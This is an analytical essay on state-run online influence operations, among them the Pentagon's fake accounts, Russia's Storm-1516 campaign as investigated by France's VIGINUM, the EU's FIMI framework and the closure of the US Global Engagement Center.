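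It is hard to name anything the Initiative achieved. Chris Williamson, a Labour MP and one of its fiercest critics, told the Commons that it had taken credit for stopping the appointment of Pedro Baños to a senior security post in Spain. An organization's claim about its own influence is weak evidence, but if this one is true, the Initiative's clearest success was an intervention in an allied country's politics. Williamson's article *The chilling manipulations of the Institute for Statecraft*, in the left-wing newspaper *Morning Star*, presented the project as a return to Cold War tactics.

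### The Pentagon's fake accounts

The American military has run news websites for foreign audiences since about 2008, and it disclosed its sponsorship of the early ones. It also used fake people. In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping groups of accounts and gave part of the data to outside researchers. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes personas with computer-generated faces, invented news outlets and petitions, all promoting American interests in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world. One of the sham outlets claimed to debunk myths. Many accounts were recognizable as fake because they posted in the first second of a minute, at intervals of 15 or 30 minutes.

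Few people responded. The average tweet drew 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Two Facebook videos reached hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data openly declared their link to the American military. Two accounts are limited evidence, but they suggest that hiding the link did little to win an audience.

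Neither platform named an organization. Meta gave the United States as the country of origin, and Twitter listed the United States and Britain as "presumptive" origins. A month later the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its secret online operations. According to *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their posts were true. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, had co-written the 2022 report.

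Some of what they had posted was far worse than the report showed. In June 2024 Reuters published an investigation, which Interaksyon carried as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). In March 2020 Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that COVID-19 might have come from Fort Detrick, the base that the KGB had blamed for AIDS. The American government had answered the KGB's claim with a documented report in 1987, but this time the military created fake accounts posing as Filipinos. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, most created in summer 2020, that disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Their slogan was Tagalog for "China is the virus". In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

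At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign, and one recalled arguing that "we're stooping lower than the Chinese". But Mark Esper, the defense secretary, had signed a secret order in 2019 that let commanders go ahead without the diplomats' consent. In summer 2020 Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily spotted the accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop the COVID messages but did not. After Facebook took its complaint to the Biden White House, the National Security Council banned the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, though some deceptive posts continued into the summer.

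Officers who defended the campaign cited rivalry with China, which was winning friends with vaccines that the United States was not supplying. One officer said "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". A Pentagon spokeswoman pointed to China's own disinformation about the virus. Critics said the campaign had put lives at risk for political gain. Greg Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, said it "crosses a line".

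Nobody knows whether the campaign led to deaths. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines, and many distrusted China over the South China Sea. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, and Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts. Any benefit to the United States is equally hard to find, since Sinovac remained the main vaccine in the country until early 2022.

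In a document dated the day of a Philippine Senate hearing in June 2024, the Pentagon conceded "some missteps in our Covid-related messaging" and said it had improved oversight since 2022, according to a Reuters report in *The Express Tribune*. Commanders must again work with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations. But the changes were partial. In its audit, the Pentagon also faulted its main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts badly, and in February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue secret influence work.

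DiResta has since linked the contractor to seven newer news sites that carry only a general notice of American government funding. The sites seem to get their audience by buying advertisements, which have brought them more than 67 million views on X. In a sample of 42 articles from one site, she found one major factual error, but the choice of stories was consistently hostile to China. Some readers suspected that something was wrong and asked who was paying, but she found only one who correctly named the American government.

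### What exposure did to later accusations

When a state is caught using hidden personas, the governments it accuses can easily point to that in reply, and several have. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the 2022 findings in *Deceptive tactics deployed to promote pro-West, anti-China narratives on social media*. The *South China Morning Post* went further than the researchers had, writing that the United States and Britain were behind the accounts. After the Reuters investigation, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Washington had "persistently manipulated social media to spread disinformation", as quoted in the Philippine press in *China on recent Reuters exposé*. Risky Business, a cybersecurity publication, argued in 2022 that reporting on the fake accounts probably had more effect than the accounts themselves.

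The best evidence that pointing to the accuser's own misdeeds works comes from an experiment. Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, asked 2,452 Americans in 2021 to read invented news stories. In one, the American government exposed Russia, Turkey or Germany for secretly funding a candidate in a French election and threatened punishment. Another was about refugees. Across both stories, 56% of respondents approved of the American response when the accused country did not reply. Approval fell to 38% when the country replied that the United States had recently done the same and fact-checkers confirmed it. Support for sanctions fell from 59% to 49%. Replies citing older American misdeeds reduced support somewhat less, and those citing unrelated misdeeds less still. It made little difference whether the reply came from Russia or Germany. In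 a second experiment, with 3,200 people, American officials dismissed, admitted or justified the charge, and often recovered little of the lost support.

The experiment measured whether Americans approved of their government's conduct, so it does not show that they stopped believing the accusation. A person can think Washington hypocritical and still accept that Russia did it. One respondent wrote "Pot calling the kettle black", which implies that the accusation is true. The stories were also about money for candidates and the treatment of refugees, and none involved fake accounts. People in Manila or Nairobi, whose trust the United States was trying to win, might react more or less strongly.

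No study outside the laboratory appears to have tested whether foreign editors, officials or voters became less willing to believe accurate American or British accusations after 1978, 2018, 2022 or 2024. Accused governments also don't need a recent scandal to attack their accusers. When the State Department published a report on Chinese information manipulation in September 2023, the Chinese foreign ministry's response, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US State Department's Report Targeting China* (2023), cited Operation Mockingbird, an alleged Cold War scheme to manipulate the press, and the false case for invading Iraq. It did not mention the fake accounts exposed a year earlier. Beijing would have rejected the report whatever the Pentagon had done. Any loss of credibility was among people who had not made up their minds, whose views nobody has measured.

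Suspicion can also fall on people who had no part in running the covert work. Declassified Australia's *THE 'MOST EXTENSIVE COVERT PRO-WESTERN INFO OP' ON SOCIAL MEDIA* (2022), an article about the Pentagon's accounts, described Ben Nimmo, co-author of the ten-link kill chain, as a former consultant to the Integrity Initiative. It also called his research on a suspected Russian operation before Britain's 2019 election an attempt to link Corbyn to Moscow. It argued against that research by listing his associations, without discussing his evidence.

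## EUvsDisinfo and France's VIGINUM

The Information Research Department and the Pentagon's fake accounts depended on readers not knowing who was speaking, but two European bodies, EUvsDisinfo and VIGINUM, publish under their own names. EUvsDisinfo, a website that the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has run since 2015, lists false or misleading statements from pro-Kremlin sources and rebuts them. VIGINUM, which France founded in 2021, belongs to the SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. It judges operations rather than individual claims, and a decree limits it to those that meet four conditions.

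### Judging claims and judging conduct

EU governments first asked the EEAS to deal with Russian disinformation in 2015, because of Russia's aggression against Ukraine, according to the service's *Information Integrity and Countering Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference (FIMI)*. EUvsDisinfo's method resembles that of the Active Measures Working Group. Readers can check each rebuttal and use a catalogue kept for years to see which stories keep coming back.

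The weak point of this approach is that Europeans can share the Kremlin's opinions without its help. A European newspaper column that blames NATO for the war in Ukraine may match a Russian talking point exactly. An official who lists it as disinformation takes a side in a domestic argument and passes judgement on a newspaper. The American group ran less of this risk because it accused only foreigners.

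FIMI is about conduct, so the EEAS can avoid most such rulings. Its analysts break an incident into actions, such as copying a newspaper's logo or posting the same video from dozens of new accounts. They describe these actions with DISARM, a public catalogue that gives each technique a name and a number, and store the results in a data format that computer-security teams already used. Analysts in different countries can then compare cases without having to agree about politics. The EEAS and VIGINUM also share a definition of an "information manipulation set", which is the accounts, websites and habits in a lasting operation that seem to come from one operator. Analysts don't need to know who the operator is, so they can track an operation for years before accusing anyone.

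A focus on conduct also covers activity that a catalogue of falsehoods would miss. The EEAS counts it as manipulation when China pressures critics abroad, or their families, to keep quiet, even though this produces no false statement to rebut.

The EEAS classed 86% of the channels it mapped for 2025 as "state-aligned", meaning that their content fits a state's aims but nobody has shown that the state runs them. It links channels on its map when they appear in the same incident, which can happen because a Russian operator controls a channel or because its owner liked the story and reposted it. An owner who only reposted the story could still fairly object to the label. The EEAS warns that its data are a selective sample, shaped by the regions and languages it monitors.

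EUvsDisinfo kept rebutting Russian stories through 2025 while the EEAS built up its analysis of conduct, so the EU now uses both methods.

### From exposing operations to disrupting them

The EEAS has published four reports on FIMI threats since 2023. The first three set out a method for analysing incidents, a range of possible responses and a scheme for linking channels to states. The fourth, from March 2026, is mainly about deterrence, which the EEAS defines as changing an actor's costs and benefits so that it decides not to act. It describes influence operations as an industry in which states plan and fund the work and contractors carry it out. Governments should therefore act against the suppliers before the posts appear.

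The plan divides an operation into three layers: the organizations that fund and run it, the digital equipment they use, and the content. It matches four instruments to these layers: sanctions, which can bar European companies from hosting a contractor's websites, police action, platform regulation (partly through the EU's Digital Services Act), and "resilience", which includes media literacy and public exposure.

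The EU has used sanctions most. By early 2026 it had listed about 150 people and organizations for information manipulation under its Ukraine sanctions, 12 under its Belarus sanctions, and more than 50 under a newer set aimed at Russian destabilization. The examples of police work show that police can break up online networks, but they are less convincing because none involved a state's propaganda contractors. In one, officers arrested seven cybercriminals and shut down a service behind 49 million fake accounts. In another, they acted against a pro-Russian group that knocked websites offline. Others concern terrorist propaganda. Removals by platforms are more relevant examples. TikTok removed more than 13,000 fake accounts active around Moldova's 2025 election, and Meta removed two campaigns in Africa whose operators had kept going after earlier removals.

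Comparing two pro-Russian operations gives the plan some support. The operators of Doppelgänger, a network of copied newspaper sites, are under EU sanctions. In 2025 its activity held steady or fell slightly. It set up fewer lookalike web addresses and seems to have given up its usual methods on Meta's platforms. Operation Overload, which the EEAS has not attributed to anyone, grew sharply and put out more than 700 fake videos. Roughly this pattern would be expected if sanctions and account removals made Doppelgänger's work harder. But the sanctioned company behind Doppelgänger also runs a group of sham news sites, which still published about 15 articles a week. With so few cases, other explanations are just as possible, including a client's change of priorities.

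The plan also depends on national authorities that may be weak. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from a Brussels research group, reports that false claims of electoral fraud were the main theme of disinformation around Spain's general election in November 2026. The Spanish regulator responsible for the Digital Services Act lacked the powers to press platforms about this disinformation. Late in 2026, France's media regulator, Arcom, sent Meta, Telegram and X formal notices ordering them to block the accounts of sanctioned Russian media, after they had ignored its earlier letters or had only cut off the accounts' advertising income.

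### VIGINUM's legal test

The July 2021 decree that created VIGINUM limits the agency to operations that meet four conditions. A foreign state or other foreign body must be involved, directly or indirectly. The material must make plainly inaccurate or misleading claims. Its spread must be artificial or automated, as well as massive and deliberate. Finally, the material must be capable of harming France's fundamental interests.

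VIGINUM works from publicly accessible online content. A second decree, in December 2021, restricted automated collection to large platforms and limited how long the agency could keep the data. An ethics and scientific committee, chaired by a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, follows the agency's work. This provides some scrutiny by people who do not run the investigations, though the committee reports to the prime minister, whose government the agency serves.

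The French test is narrower than the EU's concept because it still requires inaccurate or misleading claims. RT's alleged secret payments to Tenet Media count as FIMI, but VIGINUM would also have to find such claims in the videos. In 2017 Russian military intelligence hacked and leaked material from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. If a foreign service did this again with only genuine papers, the operation might fall outside the French test, although it could do more damage than a forgery.

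In return, the test protects domestic speech. A French citizen's false post about a minister is outside VIGINUM's remit unless there is also foreign involvement and an artificial campaign, and an official who wanted to use the agency against an opposition party would have to get round all four conditions. This protection still depends largely on how strictly VIGINUM applies them, because "fundamental interests" is a broad phrase and "indirect" involvement could cover a great deal. In its best-known investigation, the agency concluded that the activity met the criteria but did not go through them one by one. That case was easy, because the stories were invented and the evidence of Russian involvement was strong.

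### How Storm-1516 works

That investigation concerned Storm-1516, Microsoft's original name for a Russian campaign active since at least August 2023. VIGINUM studied 77 of its operations up to 5 March 2025, and the SGDSN published the results that May. Typically, each operation spread one invented story. Thirty-five of the stories attacked Ukraine. Their most frequent theme, used 14 times, was that President Volodymyr Zelensky and people close to him had stolen Western aid to buy luxuries, including two yachts, a casino in Cyprus and a car that had belonged to Hitler. The other 42 mostly concerned Western countries and politicians or exiled Russian dissidents. At least 20 targeted elections, 12 of them the 2024 American presidential election and others votes in Germany, France and the EU.

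The operators followed up some of their stories. In August 2023 an invented journalist called Mohammed al-Alawi claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa in an Egyptian resort for $5 million. In December a man posing as al-Alawi's brother claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered him for revealing it. Egyptian news sites, which the operators had probably paid, ran the story, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it.

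The operators usually begin with a "whistle-blower". In 45 of the 77 cases, the story first appeared on a throwaway account created or bought for the purpose. One account belonged to "Jules Vincent", a supposed freelance journalist who posted about ecology for nearly two weeks before releasing a video about toxic waste in Ukraine. In at least 18 other cases, the story started on CopyCop, a network of sham news sites and related accounts. The people heard or seen in the videos were probably hired amateurs in more than half of the operations. Many read from a script, and most of those speaking French or English had strong Eastern European accents. Since at least early 2024, the operators have used AI to clone voices, animate stolen faces and rewrite real news articles to fill the CopyCop sites.

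VIGINUM calls the next step laundering, and confirmed it in at least half of the operations. An article repeating the story appears in a news outlet outside the West, often in Africa or the Middle East, so that later posts can cite a source with no visible tie to Russia. In July 2024 a YouTube account accused Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, of paying for sex in Nigeria. A Nigerian news site carried the claim the next day, and a day later pro-Russian accounts began citing that report.

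VIGINUM thinks the operators pay many of these outlets and influencers, but the evidence is good for only a few of them. An American who ran an X account admitted taking $100 from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian Australian sheltering in Russia's consulate in Sydney, for a post. The news site *The South African* said an intermediary had paid it about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would admit 1.9 million Kenyan workers. At least seven other articles carried labels such as "sponsored". For the rest, VIGINUM infers payment from the pattern of publication.

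Finally, CopyCop sites, pro-Russian influencers and other Russian networks spread the story until people outside the operation share it. Some stories drew millions of views on X, and a few American politicians repeated them. Researchers at Clemson University found that in its first 48 hours, the claim about the murdered journalist appeared in 35% of X posts containing the word "Zelensky". That figure measures circulation and may include posts by the operators themselves and by people mocking the story. VIGINUM considers the effect on public debate hard to estimate.

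The EEAS found that Storm-1516 drew real engagement in 2025, but it also describes the operation's AI videos as easy to recognize as fakes and low in impact. Both may be true if the videos matter less than the paid accounts and borrowed outlets that carry them. In that case, better detection of AI-made video would do little to stop the operation.

France was a smaller target than the official reaction suggested. VIGINUM describes one operation aimed at the 2024 snap parliamentary election. Operators copied the website of Macron's coalition, using an address two digits different from the real one, and offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for their support. To claim it, voters had to send their social security number to the party's real email address. Videos aimed at French audiences showed fake Hamas members threatening the Paris Olympics and fake Islamists threatening to burn down Notre-Dame.

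### Evidence and accusation

VIGINUM published much more evidence than the Active Measures Working Group usually could. An annex to the SGDSN report lists all 77 operations by date, usually with a link to a saved copy of the first post. Other annexes list the CopyCop web addresses, the outlets that laundered stories and the techniques used. Outsiders can retrace most of the argument because the agency relied on public material and had few secret sources to protect.

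The evidence is strongest on John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016. VIGINUM tied 293 websites to CopyCop by how their owner had registered, set up and hosted them. Several early ones shared servers with sites Dougan had openly claimed. On one day in May 2024, he registered at least 84 web addresses that imitated news outlets.

VIGINUM also concluded from two similar cases that Storm-1516 must have coordinated with Project Lakhta, the organization behind the Internet Research Agency. In one case, Lakhta set up a website in October 2023 that pretended to recruit French volunteers for a Ukrainian battalion. Ten days later Storm-1516 released a video of a supposed recruit, which brought the site attention.

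VIGINUM was more cautious about who was in charge. The *Washington Post*, citing documents from a European intelligence service, had named Yuri Khoroshenkiy, an alleged officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as the operation's paymaster. The US Treasury had put sanctions on a Moscow think tank and its director for directing some of the work. VIGINUM found a 2022 conference programme that listed Dougan and the think tank's deputy director, whose name was nearly the same as Khoroshenkiy's. Leaked data also gave GRU headquarters as Khoroshenkiy's address. But the agency said it could not confirm that Khoroshenkiy, his alleged unit or the think tank had directly run Storm-1516.

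The French government went further than VIGINUM's report on the day it came out. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) called Storm-1516 a group "created by Russia as part of its information war". VIGINUM had linked the group to people and organizations close to the Russian government and described a Russian intelligence service as a possible coordinator. The ministry may have had secret intelligence that justified its firmer wording, but readers had no way to know. Because the agency published its findings separately, anyone who doubts the ministry's accusation can still check how far the agency's evidence supports it.

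The accusation was part of a larger change in French policy. For years French officials had avoided publicly naming states behind hostile acts, partly because an accusation might commit them to a harsher response than they wanted. In April 2025 France attributed a series of cyberattacks to the GRU, and on 13 May, a week after the Storm-1516 report, Macron announced that France would systematically name Russia. Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire (2025), in *Calling Out Russia*, trace these steps and point to a domestic motive. Macron had complained that the French worried more about "veiled women" than about Russia, and he seems to have wanted them to take the Russian threat more seriously.

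In March 2025 General Jacques Langlade de Montgros, the head of French military intelligence, warned against declassifying too much. VIGINUM's reliance on public material reduces the risk to secret sources but does not remove the political risk. Jalabert and colleagues note that the new policy applies only to Russia and that France has treated China differently. VIGINUM can follow strict criteria and still serve a selective policy, because ministers decide which findings lead to an accusation.

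VIGINUM also has to deal with people who are not clearly foreign agents. The SGDSN report names several influencers, including Adrien Bocquet, a former French soldier living in Russia, who first published one of the stories. It separates people the operators enlisted from those who only repeated a story, and acknowledges that some in the second group may belong in the first. Like the EEAS's "state-aligned" label, this requires judging the motives of people who may just hold pro-Russian views. But the distinction at least lets such people argue that they repeated a story without helping to plant it.

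### What happened to Storm-1516 afterwards

The publicity did not stop Storm-1516. In July 2026, DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* still described it as one of the most active Russian networks. The EEAS had warned in March that methods Russia used in Moldova in 2025 were reappearing in Armenia before its June election. Analysts could thus anticipate Russia's next target, but this did not keep Russia from trying to interfere there.

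The EU imposed sanctions on Dougan in December 2025. They may have cut him off from European banks and hosting companies, but he lives in Russia and works for Russian clients, so he can manage without much of that. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, Russia gave him a state medal the same month for his part in the "information war". The medal suggests that exposure had not harmed his standing in Moscow.

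Earlier exposure may have made the operators more careful. According to the SGDSN report, since January 2024 CopyCop's operators have stopped making mistakes that public reports had described, and have increasingly used services that hide where a site is hosted. At about that time, Western hosting companies blocked several of Dougan's older sites. According to the *Washington Post*'s documents, he may then have turned to the think tank and the GRU for a new server. If so, the blocking delayed him somewhat and drew him closer to the Russian state.

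Journalists had exposed dozens of the operation's fake accounts, but by May 2025 the platforms had suspended few of them, even though they could have acted under their own rules. Outlets that had laundered a story reacted faster and often deleted the article once fact-checkers had refuted it, but usually after the story had spread.

Nobody has measured whether French readers became harder to fool. Jalabert and colleagues say the effect of such disclosures on audiences is difficult to assess, and add that research suggests publicly attributing cyberattacks has not deterred attackers. Exposure might do more to deter influence operations because, unlike cyberattacks, they need an audience's trust, but the history of Storm-1516 so far gives little sign of this.

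### The 2027 election and the spread of the model

France will elect a president in spring 2027, and it already attracts more foreign influence activity than almost any other country. In 2025 the EEAS recorded 107 incidents aimed at France, compared with 112 aimed at Ukraine. It also found that Russian operations around elections tend to attack leading candidates months ahead, turn to divisive domestic issues during the campaign, and question the honesty of the vote in the final weeks. If that pattern holds, attacks on the leading French candidates would begin around the end of 2026.

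Some of the French preparations go beyond foreign operations. EU DisinfoLab reports that Arcom will require leading YouTube and social media creators to follow the rules on political balance that already bind television and radio, and will be able to punish those who don't comply. These creators are mostly French citizens speaking to a French audience, and VIGINUM's criteria were written to exclude them. VIGINUM supported a more modest project in December 2026, a three-day competition in which students built tools to detect information threats. The two bodies have separate powers, but creators who resent Arcom's rules may not distinguish between them, and a dispute over the rules could damage trust in VIGINUM during the campaign.

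Other governments are now copying the French agency or parts of it. In July 2026 the Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament he was setting up an organization to counter foreign influence on elections, according to NL Times' *Dutch government establishing an organization to fight foreign influence on elections* (2026). In November the OECD's *Toward an Institutional Approach to Tackling Foreign Information Threats in the Netherlands* (2026) examined how the country could create a dedicated government mechanism while protecting freedom of expression. The paper covers more than elections and uses France, Lithuania and Sweden as models.

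Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022, follows a third model. Like VIGINUM, it analyses foreign operations, but it also works to strengthen the population's ability to resist them and supports other public bodies and the media. Such an agency can be useful without publicly accusing anyone, but its success is harder to demonstrate because it has no list of exposed operations to point to.

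In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile states' information attacks. Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) compares it to VIGINUM and the Swedish agency, and notes that the British centre's remit was still undefined two months later. Alliance4Europe has an interest in the outcome, because it wants the centre to join a European response network, but its point about the remit is a serious one. France set VIGINUM's conditions in the decree that created it, before the agency had accused anyone. If Britain writes its rules only after the centre's first disputed case, the government of the day will be deciding what counts as foreign interference in an argument it is already part of.

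## The Global Engagement Center, 2016–2025

In December 2016 Congress gave the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC) a job much like VIGINUM's. Congress restricted the GEC to foreign propaganda but set no test like France's four conditions for deciding which campaigns qualified. The GEC did much of its work by paying outside groups and companies. Those payments caused most of its political trouble, far more than anything it published about Russia or China.

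### From terrorist messaging to state propaganda

The GEC was the fourth in a series of State Department offices, starting in 2006, that tried to coordinate the government's response to hostile propaganda, at first mainly from terrorists. President Obama created it by executive order in March 2016 to coordinate messages to foreign audiences that would weaken terrorist groups. Nine months later Congress widened its task in the annual defence act. The GEC would now lead federal efforts to "recognize, understand, expose, and counter" propaganda and disinformation from foreign states too. Congress also let it fund outside groups, including local news media and researchers. The act required the GEC to close after eight years, so its opponents could end it by blocking a renewal.

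The fullest account of how the GEC worked is *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022), by the State Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. In late 2021 the inspectors counted 167 staff, 117 of them contractors. The GEC's budget for fiscal year 2020 was $74 million, including $60 million that Congress had appropriated.

The GEC was much larger than the Active Measures Working Group, but that group's members came from the agencies that held the evidence. The GEC had a legal mandate to lead those agencies, but they largely acted independently. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office all started their own work on disinformation, and some agencies had far more money for it than the GEC did. The inspectors concluded that the GEC supported others' efforts rather than leading them.

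American officials estimated in July 2026 that China spends $40 billion a year on propaganda and influence operations, according to IANS's *US vows stronger push against Chinese propaganda* (2026). At that rate, China would spend the equivalent of the GEC's 2020 budget in about 16 hours. This comparison exaggerates the gap in spending between the two countries, because the United States paid separately for broadcasters such as Voice of America and for the Pentagon's influence work.

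### Reports, grants and agreements

In August 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the GEC released *The Pillars of Russia's Disinformation and Propaganda Ecosystem*, one of its best-received publications. The report used public sources to describe Russia's methods and the outlets that carried its stories, so that foreign officials, journalists and researchers could do their own analysis. The people outside the GEC whom the inspectors interviewed found it useful, and several at the State Department wanted more like it.

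The GEC told the inspectors that the report had helped to "significantly degrade" the reach of Russian proxy sites on social media. The inspectors repeated this claim without giving figures. Platforms may well have acted on the report, but they had their own data on such sites and had removed Russian accounts before the report appeared. The GEC was also poorly placed to judge the report's effect because, the inspectors found, it had no comprehensive plan for evaluating its programmes. Russian operators kept using proxy sites, as the later CopyCop sites show.

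Later publications included the 2023 report on China's manipulation of information and shorter papers on particular Russian organizations. *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* (Scherling, 2025) mentions fact sheets on the broadcaster RT and on African Initiative, a Russian news agency that claimed to build bridges between Russia and Africa.

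The GEC also tried publicizing Russian projects in Africa and Latin America at an early stage. This makes sense because an editor who already knows who is behind a story can refuse it, while a correction usually arrives after most people have seen the story. But success is very hard to prove, because if the planned stories never appear, the warning may have stopped them, or the operators may have lost interest or funding.

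The GEC shared some of its analysis only with other officials, who disagreed about its value. One regional office praised a study of troll farms in El Salvador. Another agency received a report on the origins of COVID-19 with so little context that it had to ask a different GEC team for a two-page explanation of the data.

At the time of the inspection, the GEC was managing 17 grants and similar awards worth about $47 million. It also ran competitions, called Tech Challenges, for companies developing tools against disinformation. A Taiwanese winner offered free software for detecting disinformation in text and web links, and an Israeli winner built a system for finding manipulated images across several social media platforms. The inspectors singled out the competitions as a success because new projects had received money, but that does not show that the tools worked. The GEC also sent $8.5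 million to 34 embassies over two years and had no system for finding out what the embassies achieved with it.

The GEC formalized its work with allies only in 2024. That January it began a framework for countering state information manipulation together with other governments, and during the year the United States signed memoranda with European countries on identifying and exposing hostile campaigns. The GEC had done such work less formally for years, for example with Australia, and had helped several governments detect Russian-linked disinformation around their elections. Officials in the department's regional bureaus praised this help, which may have been the GEC's most useful work, but the inspectors did not measure its effect on any election.

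### What the inspectors found

The inspectors made 18 recommendations, and the GEC accepted all of them. Many of its problems came from how it had grown. Its structure dated from the years when it countered terrorist propaganda, mainly in the Middle East. It spent most of its evaluation effort on counterterrorism, which accounted for only two of its ten strategic objectives. For nearly half its existence it had no permanent, presidentially appointed head, so it often had no one to argue for it with senior officials. Other parts of the State Department also resisted it. The Middle East bureau refused to approve some GEC programmes, including one in Syria to counter Iranian propaganda.

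A more serious problem for an office that spoke in the government's name was its dependence on contractors. All 43 people in the division that produced its data reports were contractors, and the official who supervised them also oversaw six other divisions. Staff told the inspectors that contractors were deciding to publish reports without the approval of any government employee.

The GEC's strategy listed 13 risks but clearly explained how to respond to only three. Staff pointed out that the list left out damage to the GEC's reputation. Their concern proved justified 15 months after the inspection was published, when a lawsuit was filed over the GEC's dealings with American media.

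Staff relations were also poor. Employees filed 26 complaints under equal employment rules between February 2020 and October 2021, a high number for an office of that size. But most officials who dealt with the GEC spoke well of it, especially of its Russia and China teams. The inspection covered management and policy work but not political bias, so the report can't settle the accusation of bias that later led to the GEC's closure.

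### Who directed the messaging on Iran

The GEC also paid outside groups to counter Iranian influence. Earlier in 2022, State Department OIG's *Internal Controls Are Needed To Safeguard Inherently Governmental Functions* (2022) examined five of these agreements, made between fiscal years 2018 and 2020. The department asked the inspector general's auditors not to name the groups.

In four of the five agreements, the GEC gave contractors the power to approve a group's work plan, a power that federal rules reserve for government employees. In two cases a contractor also asked the groups to produce material on particular themes concerning Iran, and they did. The employee who was supposed to oversee the agreements found out nine weeks later. That employee told the auditors that the messages went against the department's guidance.

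The GEC disputed this, saying that the team's director, a government employee, had known about the messages, that officials had discussed the matter in classified meetings, and that the guidance against such messages came later. The auditors' dates partly support the GEC. The conflicting guidance came 12 days after the contractor's request, so the contractor probably did not defy an existing instruction. But the overseer, who received the new guidance, did not know there was a request to withdraw.

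The GEC handled the internal complaints badly too. When staff objected that the contractor was exceeding their authority, managers asked a grants officer to investigate. He had no power to do so and reached no conclusion, which GEC officials took to mean that nothing improper had happened. When the auditors later asked for records of the GEC's informal inquiry, nobody could find any because officials had handled it by telephone. The GEC eventually removed contractors' authority to approve work plans. Even so, an office that can't establish who told its grantees what to publish will struggle to defend itself or them against accusations that it directs propaganda.

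### The lawsuit over American media

In December 2023 Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department. They argued that the GEC had violated the First Amendment by funding organizations whose ratings and software could drive advertisers away from news outlets. One of these organizations was the Global Disinformation Index, which rated American media by their risk of spreading disinformation. The plaintiffs also objected to Disinfo Cloud, a catalogue of tools against propaganda that a company ran with GEC money. According to Scherling, the two outlets said that some of the tools had put them on lists of disfavoured publications and driven away major advertisers.

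James Rubin, the GEC's head at the time, replied in an interview with *The New York Times* that the center focused on how foreign adversaries, mainly China and Russia, manipulate world opinion. "What we do not do," he said, "is examine or analyze the US information space."

Both sides may have been right. Rubin was describing what the GEC's own staff studied, while the plaintiffs were complaining about organizations it supported. A grant for work abroad still helps sustain an organization that may also rate newspapers at home. The Foreign Office's similar defence of the Integrity Initiative had done little to calm the opposition in Britain. The GEC could have refused to fund anyone who rated American media, which would have ruled out some experienced partners but also deprived its opponents of their best example.

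To show real harm, the plaintiffs still needed evidence that particular advertisers had left because of a rating, and that GEC money had contributed to it. The judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to another court, and allowed the plaintiffs to start gathering evidence, but the case never got far enough for the court to test this.

Some people who regretted the GEC's closure accepted part of the criticism. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy publication, admitted "sloppy conflation" of disinformation with right-wing media but rejected the broader claim that work against foreign disinformation is a cover for censorship. This seems fair. The GEC's money reached organizations that judged American outlets, but that does not show that the GEC set out to silence them.

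### How the GEC closed

The GEC still had supporters in both parties, but in 2023 Republicans blocked an extension of its mandate. It closed on 23 December 2024, the expiry date Congress had set eight years earlier, while Joe Biden was still president. It then had a budget of about $61 million and more than 120 staff, according to *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The State Department moved part of the work to a smaller office, which it named Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, after the EU's term.

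NCLA (2025), the legal group that brought the suit, accused the Biden administration of bypassing Congress by continuing the same activities under a new name. The complaint has some force, since Congress had been asked to keep the office and did not. But the expiry of the GEC's mandate did not by itself bar diplomats from studying foreign propaganda, which the State Department had done long before 2016.

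Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, closed the successor office on 16 April 2025. He gave his reasons in The Federalist, one of the outlets suing his department. He said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and had spent millions to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". He gave no details in his official statement of how it had done so. In an interview the same day, he argued that answering falsehoods with facts was better than using government to silence people.

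Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that the closure, along with the dismantling of Voice of America, amounted to "completely ceding the global information space to our adversaries". In her view, Russian and Chinese officials celebrated every such cut.

Exposing a foreign operation is one way of answering falsehoods with facts, so Rubio's preference for facts over silencing does not by itself justify closing the office. If the problem was grants to groups that rated American media, he could have banned those grants and kept the analysts. Rubio's stronger reason was distrust, since a Republican administration was unlikely to rely on findings from an office that many of its supporters thought had worked against them. Elon Musk, then a close Trump ally, had called the GEC "the worst offender" in government censorship. Because the 2022 inspection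 had warned about supervision, the GEC's defenders could not point to a record of tight control.

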